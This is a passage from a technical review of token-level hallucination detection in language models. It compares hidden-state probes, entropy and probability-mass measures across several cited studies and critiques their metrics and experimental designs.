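The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues trained both linear probes and probes with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. They compared both with semantic entropy.

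| Test | What gets a score | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (detailed factual text) | Each marked entity | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | Each marked entity | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | The answer | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | The whole response | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's lead over semantic entropy is largest on long text, where semantic entropy is also at its greatest disadvantage. To compute semantic entropy for an entity, the researchers cut the response just before it and sampled ten continuations. Continuations of "She also worked at" could name several real employers, which would produce high entropy without any error. On short answers from the smaller Llama, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly below that of a simple measure of uncertainty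 in the output probabilities.

Adapters improve the AUROC, but they change the hidden states that the probe reads. Their success shows that training can make a model compute a useful error signal at the entity, which it may not have computed before. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.87 is better evidence about the original model.

The entity results don't measure false alarms on other words. Suppose a 500-token answer contains 20 marked entities of five tokens each. The AUROC depends only on the highest score in each entity, so the other 400 tokens don't affect it. A probe could give 0.95 to every comma among them and get the same AUROC, even though its heatmap would be useless to a reader.

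The MATH test is some evidence that stray high scores are not very common in mathematical text. Worked solutions have no marked entities, so the researchers used the highest score anywhere in the response. If ordinary words regularly scored close to 1, right and wrong solutions would have similar maximums, and the AUROC would be closer to 0.5 than to the reported 0.86. The test does not show where in a wrong solution the maximum fell.

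A count of false alarms over all tokens would be more informative, but the researchers instead report that the probe with adapters detects 72% of wrong entities in LongFact text when it wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 20 wrong and 80 supported entities, it would raise about 14 correct alarms and 8 false ones.

### Reading another model's errors

For each of five models, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on that model's own text, then ran it on text from the other four. The AUROCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled responses as when trained on Mistral's own.

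The probes lose little when transferred to a model reading text it didn't write. Such a model has no plan to write the wrong word, and its hidden states can't contain the writer's private uncertainty, so much of what these probes detect must be available to any model that reads the text with enough background knowledge. That fits a signal that arises at or after the wrong word better than one that depends on how the word was chosen. The writer's own hidden states may carry both kinds of signal, but the small loss in transfer suggests that the signal from choosing the word adds little for these probes.

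The probes transfer better here than they did for CH-Wang and colleagues, who went from constructed errors to a model's own. This is probably because all the errors here are natural, even when a different model made them.

Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On long text, probes trained only on trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text. In the other direction, the gap was less than 0.05. A trivia probe is trained on one answer per response, so its training data contains few examples of the names and dates found throughout a long answer.

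### Stopping a response during generation

A linear probe can run while the model writes, because it needs only a hidden state that the model has already computed. But the probe can score a token only after the token is in the text, so a system meant to hide a wrong name from the user has to delay its output slightly or replace the response.

Obeso and colleagues tested the second option on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B with a probe with adapters, trained so as to change the model's output as little as possible. When any token's score passed a threshold, they stopped the response and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered.

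The researchers report that meaningfully reducing false answers meant losing about half of the correct ones, and they don't consider the method ready for practical use. Any token can trigger the stop, so this test counts false alarms on ordinary words, which the entity AUROCs don't. But it doesn't separate correct answers lost to those alarms from correct answers lost because the answer itself scored high.

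Precise peaks would be more useful for monitoring by a second model, which could generate follow-up questions about the high-scoring passage. That is hard to do if the whole response is highlighted.

### Weak results on RAGTruth

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reports much weaker results for probes on hidden states, which the paper includes for comparison. The paper's main detector combines 33 features computed from the text and from other models, such as whether a word appears in the source document, and reaches a token AUROC of 0.840 without using hidden states.

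Both use RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses to tasks that come with source material. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat, answered questions, summarised documents or turned structured data into prose. The annotations mark spans that contradict the source or that the source doesn't support. These spans contain about 5.6% of tokens.

On each model's own responses, linear probes had token AUROCs of 0.543 for Llama-2-7B and 0.574 for Mistral-7B. A recurrent network that combined information from earlier and later tokens raised these to 0.637 and 0.631. Itkin also tried linear probes at each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers on a smaller set. The best reached only 0.527, even though choosing the layer on the test data favoured the probe.

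These figures seem to contradict the entity results, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Entity probes | RAGTruth probes |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as wrong | An entity that web search doesn't confirm | A span that the source contradicts or doesn't support |
| Models | Five, with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Training responses | About 25,000 for the main models | About 2,500 per model |
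| Comparison | Wrong entities with supported entities | Tokens in marked spans with all other tokens |
| Score | Highest in the entity | Each token's own |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.82 to 0.87 on LongFact | 0.54 to 0.57 |

The type of error could explain part of the gap. RAGTruth marks a true fact in a summary as wrong if it is missing from the source, but a probe that detects false statements about the world should give that fact a low score. This can't be the whole explanation, because CH-Wang and colleagues also studied responses based on source material, with token labels and a model's own errors, and their probes did well.

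The metric may explain more. Suppose a probe perfectly marks one token in each wrong span and scores all other tokens at random. RAGTruth spans have a mean length of 9.4 words, so the probe marks about 10.6% of the wrong tokens, and its token AUROC is

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.5 = 0.553

Itkin's linear probes score on either side of that figure. If the marked tokens scored above all others, the same probe would do very well on the span-maximum measure. A low token AUROC therefore doesn't rule out a sharp local peak, and Snel and Oh found that uncertainty in the output probabilities is concentrated at the first token of RAGTruth spans.

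But the result from Itkin's recurrent network is evidence against such a peak here. The network reads in both directions, so it could have copied a clear peak onto the neighbouring tokens, but it reached only about 0.63. It would probably have scored higher if the hidden states contained a strong signal anywhere in the span.

Overfitting is another possibility. The main hidden-state probes used four layers, or 16,384 numbers per token. When Itkin added these numbers to the 33 text features, the AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.833 to 0.793. Uninformative inputs shouldn't hurt a classifier with enough data and a suitable penalty on its weights, so this one may have been fitting noise. But the single-layer probes had a quarter as many inputs and did no better.

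The results show that good performance on entities doesn't guarantee good performance on every token of every kind of error. Itkin's conclusion that the model doesn't "know" it is hallucinating goes too far, because a probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A fairer comparison would score both sets of probes by span maximum against matched supported spans and also by token against all other text.

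### Why marked errors come in runs

Itkin also measured how often one wrong word follows another in RAGTruth. The probability that a word is in a marked span is 0.902 if the previous word is in one and 0.006 if it isn't, about 150 times lower. A probability of 0.902 implies an average run of about 1/(1 − 0.902) = 10.2 words, close to the observed mean of 9.4. Half the spans have five words or fewer, but only 10.5% are a single word.

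The transition probabilities describe the annotations, not hidden states. An annotator who marks a whole phrase creates a run of "wrong" labels even if only one word in it is responsible for the error. Itkin suggests that a model builds on its own errors once they are in the context, which could also produce runs. The transition probabilities can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Because the labelled tokens come in runs, a detector that spreads a high score over neighbouring tokens will match the labels better, wherever its evidence comes from. Itkin compared versions of the main detector and attributed 44% of its advantage over a linear classifier to word order.

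A detector can have a high token AUROC and still locate marked spans poorly. The main detector had an AUROC of 0.840. When tested on finding where marked spans start, to within three words, it found only 30% of the starts, and 17% of its predicted starts were correct.

Itkin also aligned the detector's scores on the first word of each span. On average, they rose from 0.45 just before the span to 0.65 twenty words later. This rise doesn't establish build-up, because the detector reads the response in both directions, so its score before the error already uses text from after it. The rise also can't show build-up inside the model that wrote the response, because the detector never reads that model's hidden states.

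### Labels for claims and sentences

Some heatmaps appear to show token-level probe scores when each score is for a longer piece of text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores claims. A helper model splits a long response into claims and rewrites each as a complete sentence. The researchers run that sentence through a language model, apply a probe to one hidden state, and copy the score to every word of the original passage that made the claim.

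In their example, a biography wrongly calls a linguist a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gives this claim a 0.516 probability of being false, and that score is copied to every word in the passage. The colouring would therefore look just as uniform if the evidence came from a single word.

Their comparison of positions is more informative. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.551 on the first token of the rewritten claim, 0.771 on the second-last and 0.797 on the last. The low figure for the first token is expected, because that token carries almost no information about whether the claim is true. Han and colleagues suggest that the last token works well partly because the rewritten claims all end in the same way, usually with punctuation. The probe would then not have to handle unfamiliar kinds of token.

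In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) also probed only the full stop of the final sentence. They gave a model a news article and a summary whose last sentence was either faithful to the article or contained an invented detail. The model reading the text didn't have to be the one that wrote it. Linear probes reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two news collections. On stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, F1 was 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter model and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter model.

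These results show that the full stop carries information about the sentence, but they don't show which word that information came from. The researchers traced the probe's score back to particular layers, but they averaged the layers' contributions over the words of the final sentence, which removes any information about location.

The direction may also partly separate new material from repeated material, so the probe's score might rise at every new detail, including true ones. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest scores went to passages that repeated themselves. They then added the direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B at the start of a summary. A large positive amount led to unsupported content in 86% of summaries and repetition in fewer than 5%. A large negative amount cut unsupported content to 35% but produced repetition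 in 84%.

### Separate detectors and built-in sparsity

Token labels can also train a whole model as a detector. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to flag wrong tokens in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. It also measures how many tokens the detector flags in correct solutions, which is missing from the entity results. On one standard set of problems, the smallest detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions and the largest about 1%. On incorrect solutions, both had a token F1 of about 64 out of 100.

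This is good evidence that software can locate errors in text without first dividing it into steps. The detector never reads GPT-4o-mini's hidden states, so the result isn't evidence about them. Training also changes the detector's own weights, so its scores don't show what that model represented before training.

The way these detectors handle rare errors also affects the height of their traces. If 5% of tokens are wrong, the training loss gives a weight of 0.95 to errors and 0.05 to everything else. For a token with a 10% chance of being wrong, the score that minimises the loss is

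(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean the token is probably wrong. Any probe trained with extra weight on wrong tokens has this problem, including the one in the Qwen experiment. The probe may still rank tokens well, but a heatmap of its scores will make tokens look more likely to be wrong than they are.

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) use the same kind of entity labels as Obeso and colleagues, but they replace the linear probe with a small neural network and add a penalty that discourages high scores at more than a few tokens. A narrow peak from this probe is therefore partly due to the penalty. They report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact text, against 0.902 for a linear probe. However, the accuracy they list for each probe is identical to its AUROC to four decimal places. This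 would almost never happen, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong and the improvement needs confirmation.

### How a lasting signal can produce a peak

The entity results are good evidence that a linear probe can learn a direction for "this word is wrong". They don't show that the model represents falsehood only at that word, because a probe trained on token labels can give a brief signal even when the model's own signal lasts longer.

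Suppose each hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 if the text up to and including the current word contains an error. The second is 1 if the text before the current word contains an error. Both entries are therefore 1 at every word after the error.

| | The | capital | is | Sydney | , | on | the | coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error up to and including this token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
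| Error before this token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First entry minus second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on token labels would learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which gives a perfect peak at "Sydney". A probe trained on whole answers at their final token could use either entry, and its trace would stay high to the end. This difference comes only from the labels, since the hidden states are the same in both cases.

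To test whether the probe's peak at the wrong word is only a product of its labels, researchers could train a second probe on the same responses, with every token from the error onward labelled as wrong. They should compare those tokens with tokens at similar positions in correct answers, so that the probe can't succeed simply by detecting late positions. If the second probe did as well as the first, the error would still be readable in the hidden states long after the wrong word. If it did well at the wrong word but fell to chance a few tokens later, the labels alone would not explain the peak.

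For a stricter test, researchers would learn a truth direction from separate true and false statements, without token labels, and then apply it to marked responses. They would compare its scores on wrong names and right names, and on the words after wrong names and the words after right ones. Neither the Qwen experiment nor the entity AUROCs can replace this test, because both come from probes trained on labels marking the errors.

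## Output probabilities around the wrong answer

Where a probe's trace peaks depends partly on how researchers trained the probe. A model's next-token probabilities provide a separate check, because the model computes them at every step and reading them doesn't require training a classifier. They are usually most spread out at the start of an answer, and answers that start this way are more often wrong. But a wide spread only means that the model had several plausible continuations, and the one it produced may still be correct.

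### Entropy and the previous hidden state

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it uses the probability of each token in the vocabulary instead of the share of answers in each group. If the model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40% after "The capital is", the entropy is 0.67, using natural logarithms. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

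Researchers usually plot the entropy at the token the model emits next, so the 0.67 would appear at "Sydney". But that value comes from the hidden state at "is", while a probe score at "Sydney" comes from the hidden state at "Sydney".

| Plotted at | Hidden state behind the entropy | Hidden state behind the probe score |
|---|---|---|
| is | capital | is |
| Sydney | is | Sydney |
| , | Sydney | , |

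If both curves peak at "Sydney", the entropy peak comes from the hidden state just before the wrong word, and the probe peak comes from a state that already includes it. To compare the curves by hidden state, a researcher has to move the entropy curve one position to the left.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so high entropy can indicate that a choice is risky but not whether it was wrong.

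### Uncertainty at the first token of an error

Snel and Oh measured entropy in RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They grouped the wrong tokens by their place in the marked span and compared each group with the correct tokens. The AUROC was close to 0.8 in all four models at the first token of a span, but only slightly above 0.5 at later tokens.

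Computing the AUROC within each response gave the same average pattern, but the first-token figure varied widely. Much of this variation may be noise. The smallest Llama model's incorrect responses contain 1.8 marked spans on average, so each response's figure depends on only one or two first tokens.

A larger problem is that many correct tokens merely continue a word or a stock phrase, where entropy is low. Suppose that 40% of correct tokens start a new piece of information and 60% continue one, and that every start has higher entropy than every continuation. Suppose also that wrong starts have exactly the same entropies as correct starts. Entropy then contains no information about errors, but the AUROC at the first wrong token is still

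0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

If the later tokens of an error have the same mix of starts and continuations as correct text, their AUROC is 0.5. These invented proportions reproduce the main result without any signal of error, so the study needed a comparison between wrong starts and correct ones.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for short factual answers in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. With Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, entropy at the first answer token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer. Entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 models, the first-token AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85. Some of the peak that Snel and Oh found therefore probably reflects errors.

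The first token's entropy may still reflect question difficulty. These answers start as soon as the prompt ends, so that entropy is computed from the hidden state at the last prompt token, where pre-generation probes also find a signal. On short answers, an early signal and a peak in uncertainty at the answer can therefore be the same thing.

Once the model has written "Syd", it can assign almost all the probability to "ney" as the next token, whether Sydney is right or wrong. A probe could therefore still find evidence of the error in the later hidden states, even though entropy drops after the first token.

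### The commitment step

When a model responds in a full sentence, the answer may come many tokens after the prompt. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) define the commitment step as the generation step at which the model outputs the start of its answer. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer trivia questions in complete sentences and aligned 500 responses at that step.

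On average, entropy peaked at the commitment step in both right and wrong answers. It was higher in wrong answers throughout the response, but at the commitment step the two groups overlapped heavily (p = 0.055). The point of highest entropy in a response doesn't reliably mark the start of the answer, since it fell exactly on the commitment step in only 20% of responses and within one token of it in 32%. Entropy can be just as high at other choices. In one example, it spiked first at the choice of Britain and again later at a person's name.

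Yeom and colleagues therefore also measured the probability mass on the right answer:

P_mass(t) = Σ p(v | question, response so far), for v in S

S is the set of tokens that can start an accepted form of the right answer. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which can start another accepted name. A few less likely tokens brought the total for S to 0.501. Greedy decoding picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312, even though the right answer had more probability in total.

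In the 500 sentences, the probability mass on the right answer averaged 0.92 at the commitment step when the response was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. It was close to zero everywhere else. Its AUROC was at chance two or more steps before the commitment step, peaked at that step, and returned to chance within a few steps.

Part of this sharpness comes from the definition. After "The capital of", the next word will be "Australia", so the probability of "Canberra" is close to zero, even in a model that is certain to write "Canberra" once it reaches "The capital of Australia is". The probability mass on the right answer can be large only where an answer can begin, so an AUROC at chance earlier in the sentence isn't evidence that the hidden states there lack a signal. The measure also needs the right answer as an input, so it can't serve as a detector, and its AUROC isn't comparable with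 that of a probe that reads only hidden states.

The average of 0.77 in wrong answers is also hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. If 0.77 of the probability goes to tokens that can start the right answer, no other token can have more than 0.23. Greedy decoding could choose one of those other tokens only if the 0.77 were split across at least four tokens. Most of these wrong answers therefore probably began with a token that could also start the right answer.

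When the same model gave short answers to questions from the same two datasets, only 32% of its wrong answers had a mass of at least 0.2 on the right answer. The average there can't be above 0.45, even if the mass was 1 in all of those cases and just under 0.2 in all the others:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.456

With the unrounded counts, the limit is 0.452. An appendix on the sentence-length answers is even harder to reconcile with 0.77, because it describes wrong answers with almost no probability on the right answer at any step. According to the appendix, the researchers also located the commitment step by hand and kept only responses with one unambiguous answer. The 0.77 figure and the appendix's description could both be accurate if they refer to different sets of responses, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

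Scoring errors may account for some of the high probability mass. Yeom and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it failed a text match with a list of accepted answers. A right answer worded in a way the list didn't include would count as wrong, even when the model put nearly all its probability on that answer.

### Errors that start after the first answer token

A wrong answer can start with correct tokens. If the right answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", the error starts at "Levine", because both names share the first token, "Adam". A plot aligned on the first answer token would place the error one token too early, so a probe that peaked at "Levine" would seem to react late. An annotator would probably mark the whole name as wrong, so a plot aligned on the start of the marked span would have the same problem.

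In short-answer results from nine instruction-tuned models, Yeom and colleagues found that the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the first token in 16% to 47% of wrong answers. The share rose with model size. In roughly 80% of these cases, the model's first token could also have started the right answer, and the response went wrong later. For Qwen3.5-9B, this happened in about a quarter of wrong answers (539 of 2,117).

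In Qwen3.5-9B, entropy at the second token averaged 1.72 when that token departed from every accepted form of the answer, as "Levine" does, and 0.20 when it still matched one. Uncertainty can therefore be highest partway through a name, at the first token that makes the answer wrong.

Yeom and colleagues interpret the low entropy as early commitment to a wrong phrase. Their example is the response "George Washington Carver" where the right answer is "George Washington". But the second token, "Washington", is still correct, so low entropy at that point does little to explain the error. The relevant figure would be the entropy at "Carver", which they don't report. The example may not count as an error under their text match if the rule accepts any response that contains an accepted answer.

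Another comparison was between responses whose first token was wrong and correct responses, with at least 0.2 of the probability on the right answer in both groups. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable form of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the wrong responses and 0.78 in the correct ones. Nearly all of this gap comes from how much probability the right answer had in total, since the appendix puts the total probability across all its forms at about 0.26 and 0.79. The main text instead attributes the gap to how the probability is spread over alternative forms.

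The Saint Basil case, where the right answer lost because its probability was split across its different forms, is therefore unusual in large instruction-tuned models. Grouping forms of the same answer before choosing the most probable one corrected only 2.4% of such errors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Supplying the right first token

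If errors often come from a bad choice at the first token, supplying the right first token should correct many of them. Sok and colleagues tested this with first-token cueing, in which they wrote the first token of the right answer into the response and let the model continue. They used only questions whose answers had at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer.

Cueing corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In 13 of the 16 models, including the largest, it corrected between 40% and 50%. A random first token lowered accuracy. With Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase left it unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined.

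This is good evidence that the first token often determines whether the answer is right. Supplying the right first token can't help much with an answer like "Adam Levine", where the model already produces that token by itself.

A correct answer after the model is given the answer's first token is weaker evidence that it had learned the answer, because the cue also supplies information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with answers of the same type, such as two places, and tested each question with both its own first token and its partner's. Each token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other. They used only questions whose right first token wasn't among the model's likely candidates, and reported results for pairs of cues that the model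 had found about equally probable.

| Model | Answer changed after right cue | Answer changed after wrong cue | Lower entropy after right cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed wrong cues at least as often as right ones. But their continuations had lower entropy after the right cue than after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. The output probabilities therefore contain some information about which cue is right, even for answers the model was unlikely to give.

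Output probabilities usually aren't enough to reject the model's own wrong answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters, then chose the continuation with the best score. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but the search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers during generation. The model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. A truth probe that scored those wrong starts high would therefore add information that confidence in the continuation doesn't provide.

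### Answers settled before they are written

The mass on the right answer can't show whether a model leans towards an answer before it reaches the place to write it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, get around this by comparing two answers with each other. At each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability covers a fixed set of phrases that would state that answer. Suppose that in the middle of a sentence P(yes) is 0.0008 and P(no) is 0.0001. Both are close to zero, but δ is log 8, or about 2.08, which is a clear preference for "yes".

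Qwen3-4B had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and give its verdict at the end of a five-line response. Its preference counted as settled from the first token at which δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, provided the preference never switched to the other answer before the verdict. A δ of 2 corresponds to 88% for one answer and 12% for the other.

In the standard version, the preference settled 17 tokens before the verdict on average, which came at about token 43. In a task that compared two sums, the preference settled very near the start of the response, 31 tokens before a verdict at about token 37.

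The definition considers only tokens before the verdict, so every settled preference has a positive lead. The finding is the length of the lead, which partly depends on the template because once a response has worked out the sum, each further word before the verdict lengthens the lead. The lead was shorter in a replication with stricter checks on the output format.

The model's settled preference predicted which verdict it would write, but not whether that verdict was correct. In the comparison task, the model was right 84% of the time, but its last preference before writing the verdict always matched that verdict. In eight wrong responses, the preference settled on the wrong verdict an average of 18.6 tokens before the model wrote it.

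A truth probe can pick up a preference of this kind and appear to detect errors. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of them wrong, and answers "no" to the other 40 and gets four wrong. A probe that detects only which answer is coming, and scores "yes" higher, has an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting errors. It can't distinguish wrong "yes" answers from right ones, which would show up as an AUROC of 0.5 on the "yes" answers alone.

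Zhang and colleagues showed that this risk is real by recovering δ from hidden states with a linear readout. Within one prompt format, the readout's correlation with δ was 0.93 to 0.96, but it fell to about 0.38 to 0.44 on a reworded format left out of training. A probe that had learned to detect the coming answer might therefore do well on one format and poorly on another.

Even if a probe can read an answer early, the model may not have committed to it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is right, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10.

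Jo then studied 22 of these responses with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the response stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for ten of the 16 responses that recommended walking and five of the six that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. One explanation is that the model leaned towards walking in almost every response, which the oracle detected, but sometimes switched to driving late, after longer reasoning.

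The oracle may also have been wrong. Even on the words that recommended driving, it answered "drive" for only three of the six responses. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On text that already stated the recommendation to walk, it was right in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only two when asked an open question. Because the result comes from one prompt and six driving responses, it shows how commitment and early decodability could differ but not how often they do.

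Information can also be present in a model without controlling its output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B as it did additions. The probes could read the carried digits from the last prompt token onwards, but changing that information didn't reliably change the sum as it should have. Zhang and colleagues could likewise shift δ slightly but not reliably change the verdict.

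### Whether mistakes accumulate

A probe's scores might build up over a long response because the response itself gets less accurate. If one mistake made the next more likely, later tokens would be wrong more often, and the average score would rise even for a probe that reacted only to individual errors.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this on biographies by GPT-4o. They split each biography into short factual statements and marked each one as supported (0) or unsupported (1). They then measured how strongly the marks k statements apart were correlated:

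r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the mark for statement t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring statements and close to zero for statements further apart.

A correlation of 0.1 is weak but not negligible. If 10% of statements are wrong, this correlation means that a statement is wrong about 19% of the time after an error and about 9% of the time after a correct statement. Some of the correlation may come from single mistakes that affect two neighbouring statements. The long runs of wrong words in RAGTruth are compatible with this result because they mostly lie within one marked passage.

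Subtracting each biography's own average removes differences between subjects. A biography of an obscure person may contain errors throughout, which would raise a probe's scores from the start, but the subtraction keeps this from counting as correlation.

Zhao and colleagues also planted errors by changing a fact, such as the date of birth, in the first sentence of each biography. They then let GPT-4o continue from the original or the altered version. The table gives the share of supported statements.

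| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The altered opening had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. This is direct evidence against accumulation, though a date of birth that is off by a year has few consequences for later facts. A wrong profession, or a wrong step in a calculation whose result later steps use, might have a larger effect.

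Longer biographies were still less accurate. The share of supported statements fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The amount of earlier text didn't explain this, since a 200-word section on a person's career was about equally accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on another topic. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher when GPT-4o divided 400 words between two topics than when it wrote them all on one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't examine GPT-4o's hidden states, but this explanation fits all these results.

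Running out of facts could slowly raise average probe scores, but only slightly. Suppose a 500-word biography starts out as accurate as a 100-word one and has the same density of facts throughout. Its error rate is then 5.5% in the first 100 words and about 10.5% in the rest. If a perfect probe gave 1 to wrong statements and 0 to all others, its average score would rise from 0.055 to 0.105 over hundreds of words. This couldn't explain a climb from 0.1 to 0.9 within one sentence.

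The biographies don't rule out that the build-up comes from the model's hidden states keeping a record of an earlier error, even when the model makes no new ones. They also raise a question about the account by Ravfogel and colleagues, in which models learn to track falsehood because false statements tend to appear together in training text. A model that had learned this pattern might write more false statements after a false opening, but GPT-4o barely did. Its later training may have suppressed this tendency, or a slightly wrong date may be too weak a cue. Running a truth probe on an open model's biographies after original and altered openings would show whether the scores stay high even when the later facts are correct.

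## Edited errors and interventions on hidden states

When researchers plant an error in a text, they know exactly where it is and can compare the text with a correct version. Probes detect planted errors very well, but partly because of the words the edit introduced. To find out whether a model also uses the information a probe detects, researchers must change the hidden states and check whether the output changes. Such changes can reverse a model's true-or-false answer about a simple statement, but they have corrected few of the mistakes models make on their own.

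### Errors planted in arithmetic chains

Goel and colleagues used a program to write 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, each with a correct worked solution. They then made 900 more solutions with a wrong result at one step, which the later steps use as input. They put the earlier steps into the prompt as if the model had written them, then asked it to continue. In the main test, the right and wrong prompts differed only in the result of the first step, so the design can't reveal a signal before that result.

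They trained probes on five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. At the last prompt token, probes on each variant's best layer separated wrong prompts from right ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.994. The best measure of output uncertainty reached only 0.57 to 0.69.

The study also shows position-by-position traces for six examples, three with an error and three without. At each position, the probe scored the mean of all hidden states up to that point. In the examples with an error, the score rose above the detection threshold once the mean included the wrong number, and it stayed there. In the examples without an error, the score sometimes crossed the threshold early but then settled below it.

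The lasting rise could come from a single high score, though Goel and colleagues interpret it as a signal spread across many positions. A running mean falls slowly after a peak. Suppose the threshold is 0, ten tokens score −0.1, the wrong number scores 5, and every later token scores −0.1. The running mean then stays above 0 for the next 39 tokens. The figure's axis counts generated tokens, but the final value is the score for the whole prompt, so the traces probably show a model processing a planted error rather than making one.

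### Inserted words or a judgement of error

Probes that read the mean over the whole prompt did about as well as those that read the last token. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, they already had an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, which must come from the tokens themselves. The layer-0 mean over a prompt of T tokens is

h̄ = (n_1·e_1 + n_2·e_2 + …)/T

where e_v is the vector for token v and n_v is the number of times it occurs. A linear probe on this mean ignores word order and can't check a result against the numbers that produced it.

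The inserted words can still reveal an error. A solution with the wrong unit can have "hours" where correct solutions have "minutes", and a result ten times too large has an extra digit. The program also draws its numbers from fixed lists, so some results may occur only in wrong solutions.

At the last token, the AUROC rises from 0.50 at layer 0 to about 0.89 after one layer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal there comes from computation, not token identity. But an attention block can bring a weighted average of the earlier tokens' vectors to the last position, and a plain average of those vectors already gave an AUROC of 0.91. The first layer could therefore be moving information about the inserted words without checking the arithmetic. The further rise to about 0.99 in deeper layers is better evidence that the model checks it.

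A balanced set of problems would help separate these explanations. For example, "6 × 2 = 12" and "6 + 2 = 8" are right, and swapping their results gives two wrong equations. Every token then occurs equally often in right and wrong equations, so a linear probe on the layer-0 means has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If a probe at a deeper layer still succeeded, it would have to use the relation between the result and the operation.

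Goel and colleagues ran a different control. They trained the probe on four of their five error types and tested it on the fifth.

| Error type | What changes | AUROC on the held-out type, across the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | The result is 1 too high | 0.916 to 0.992 |
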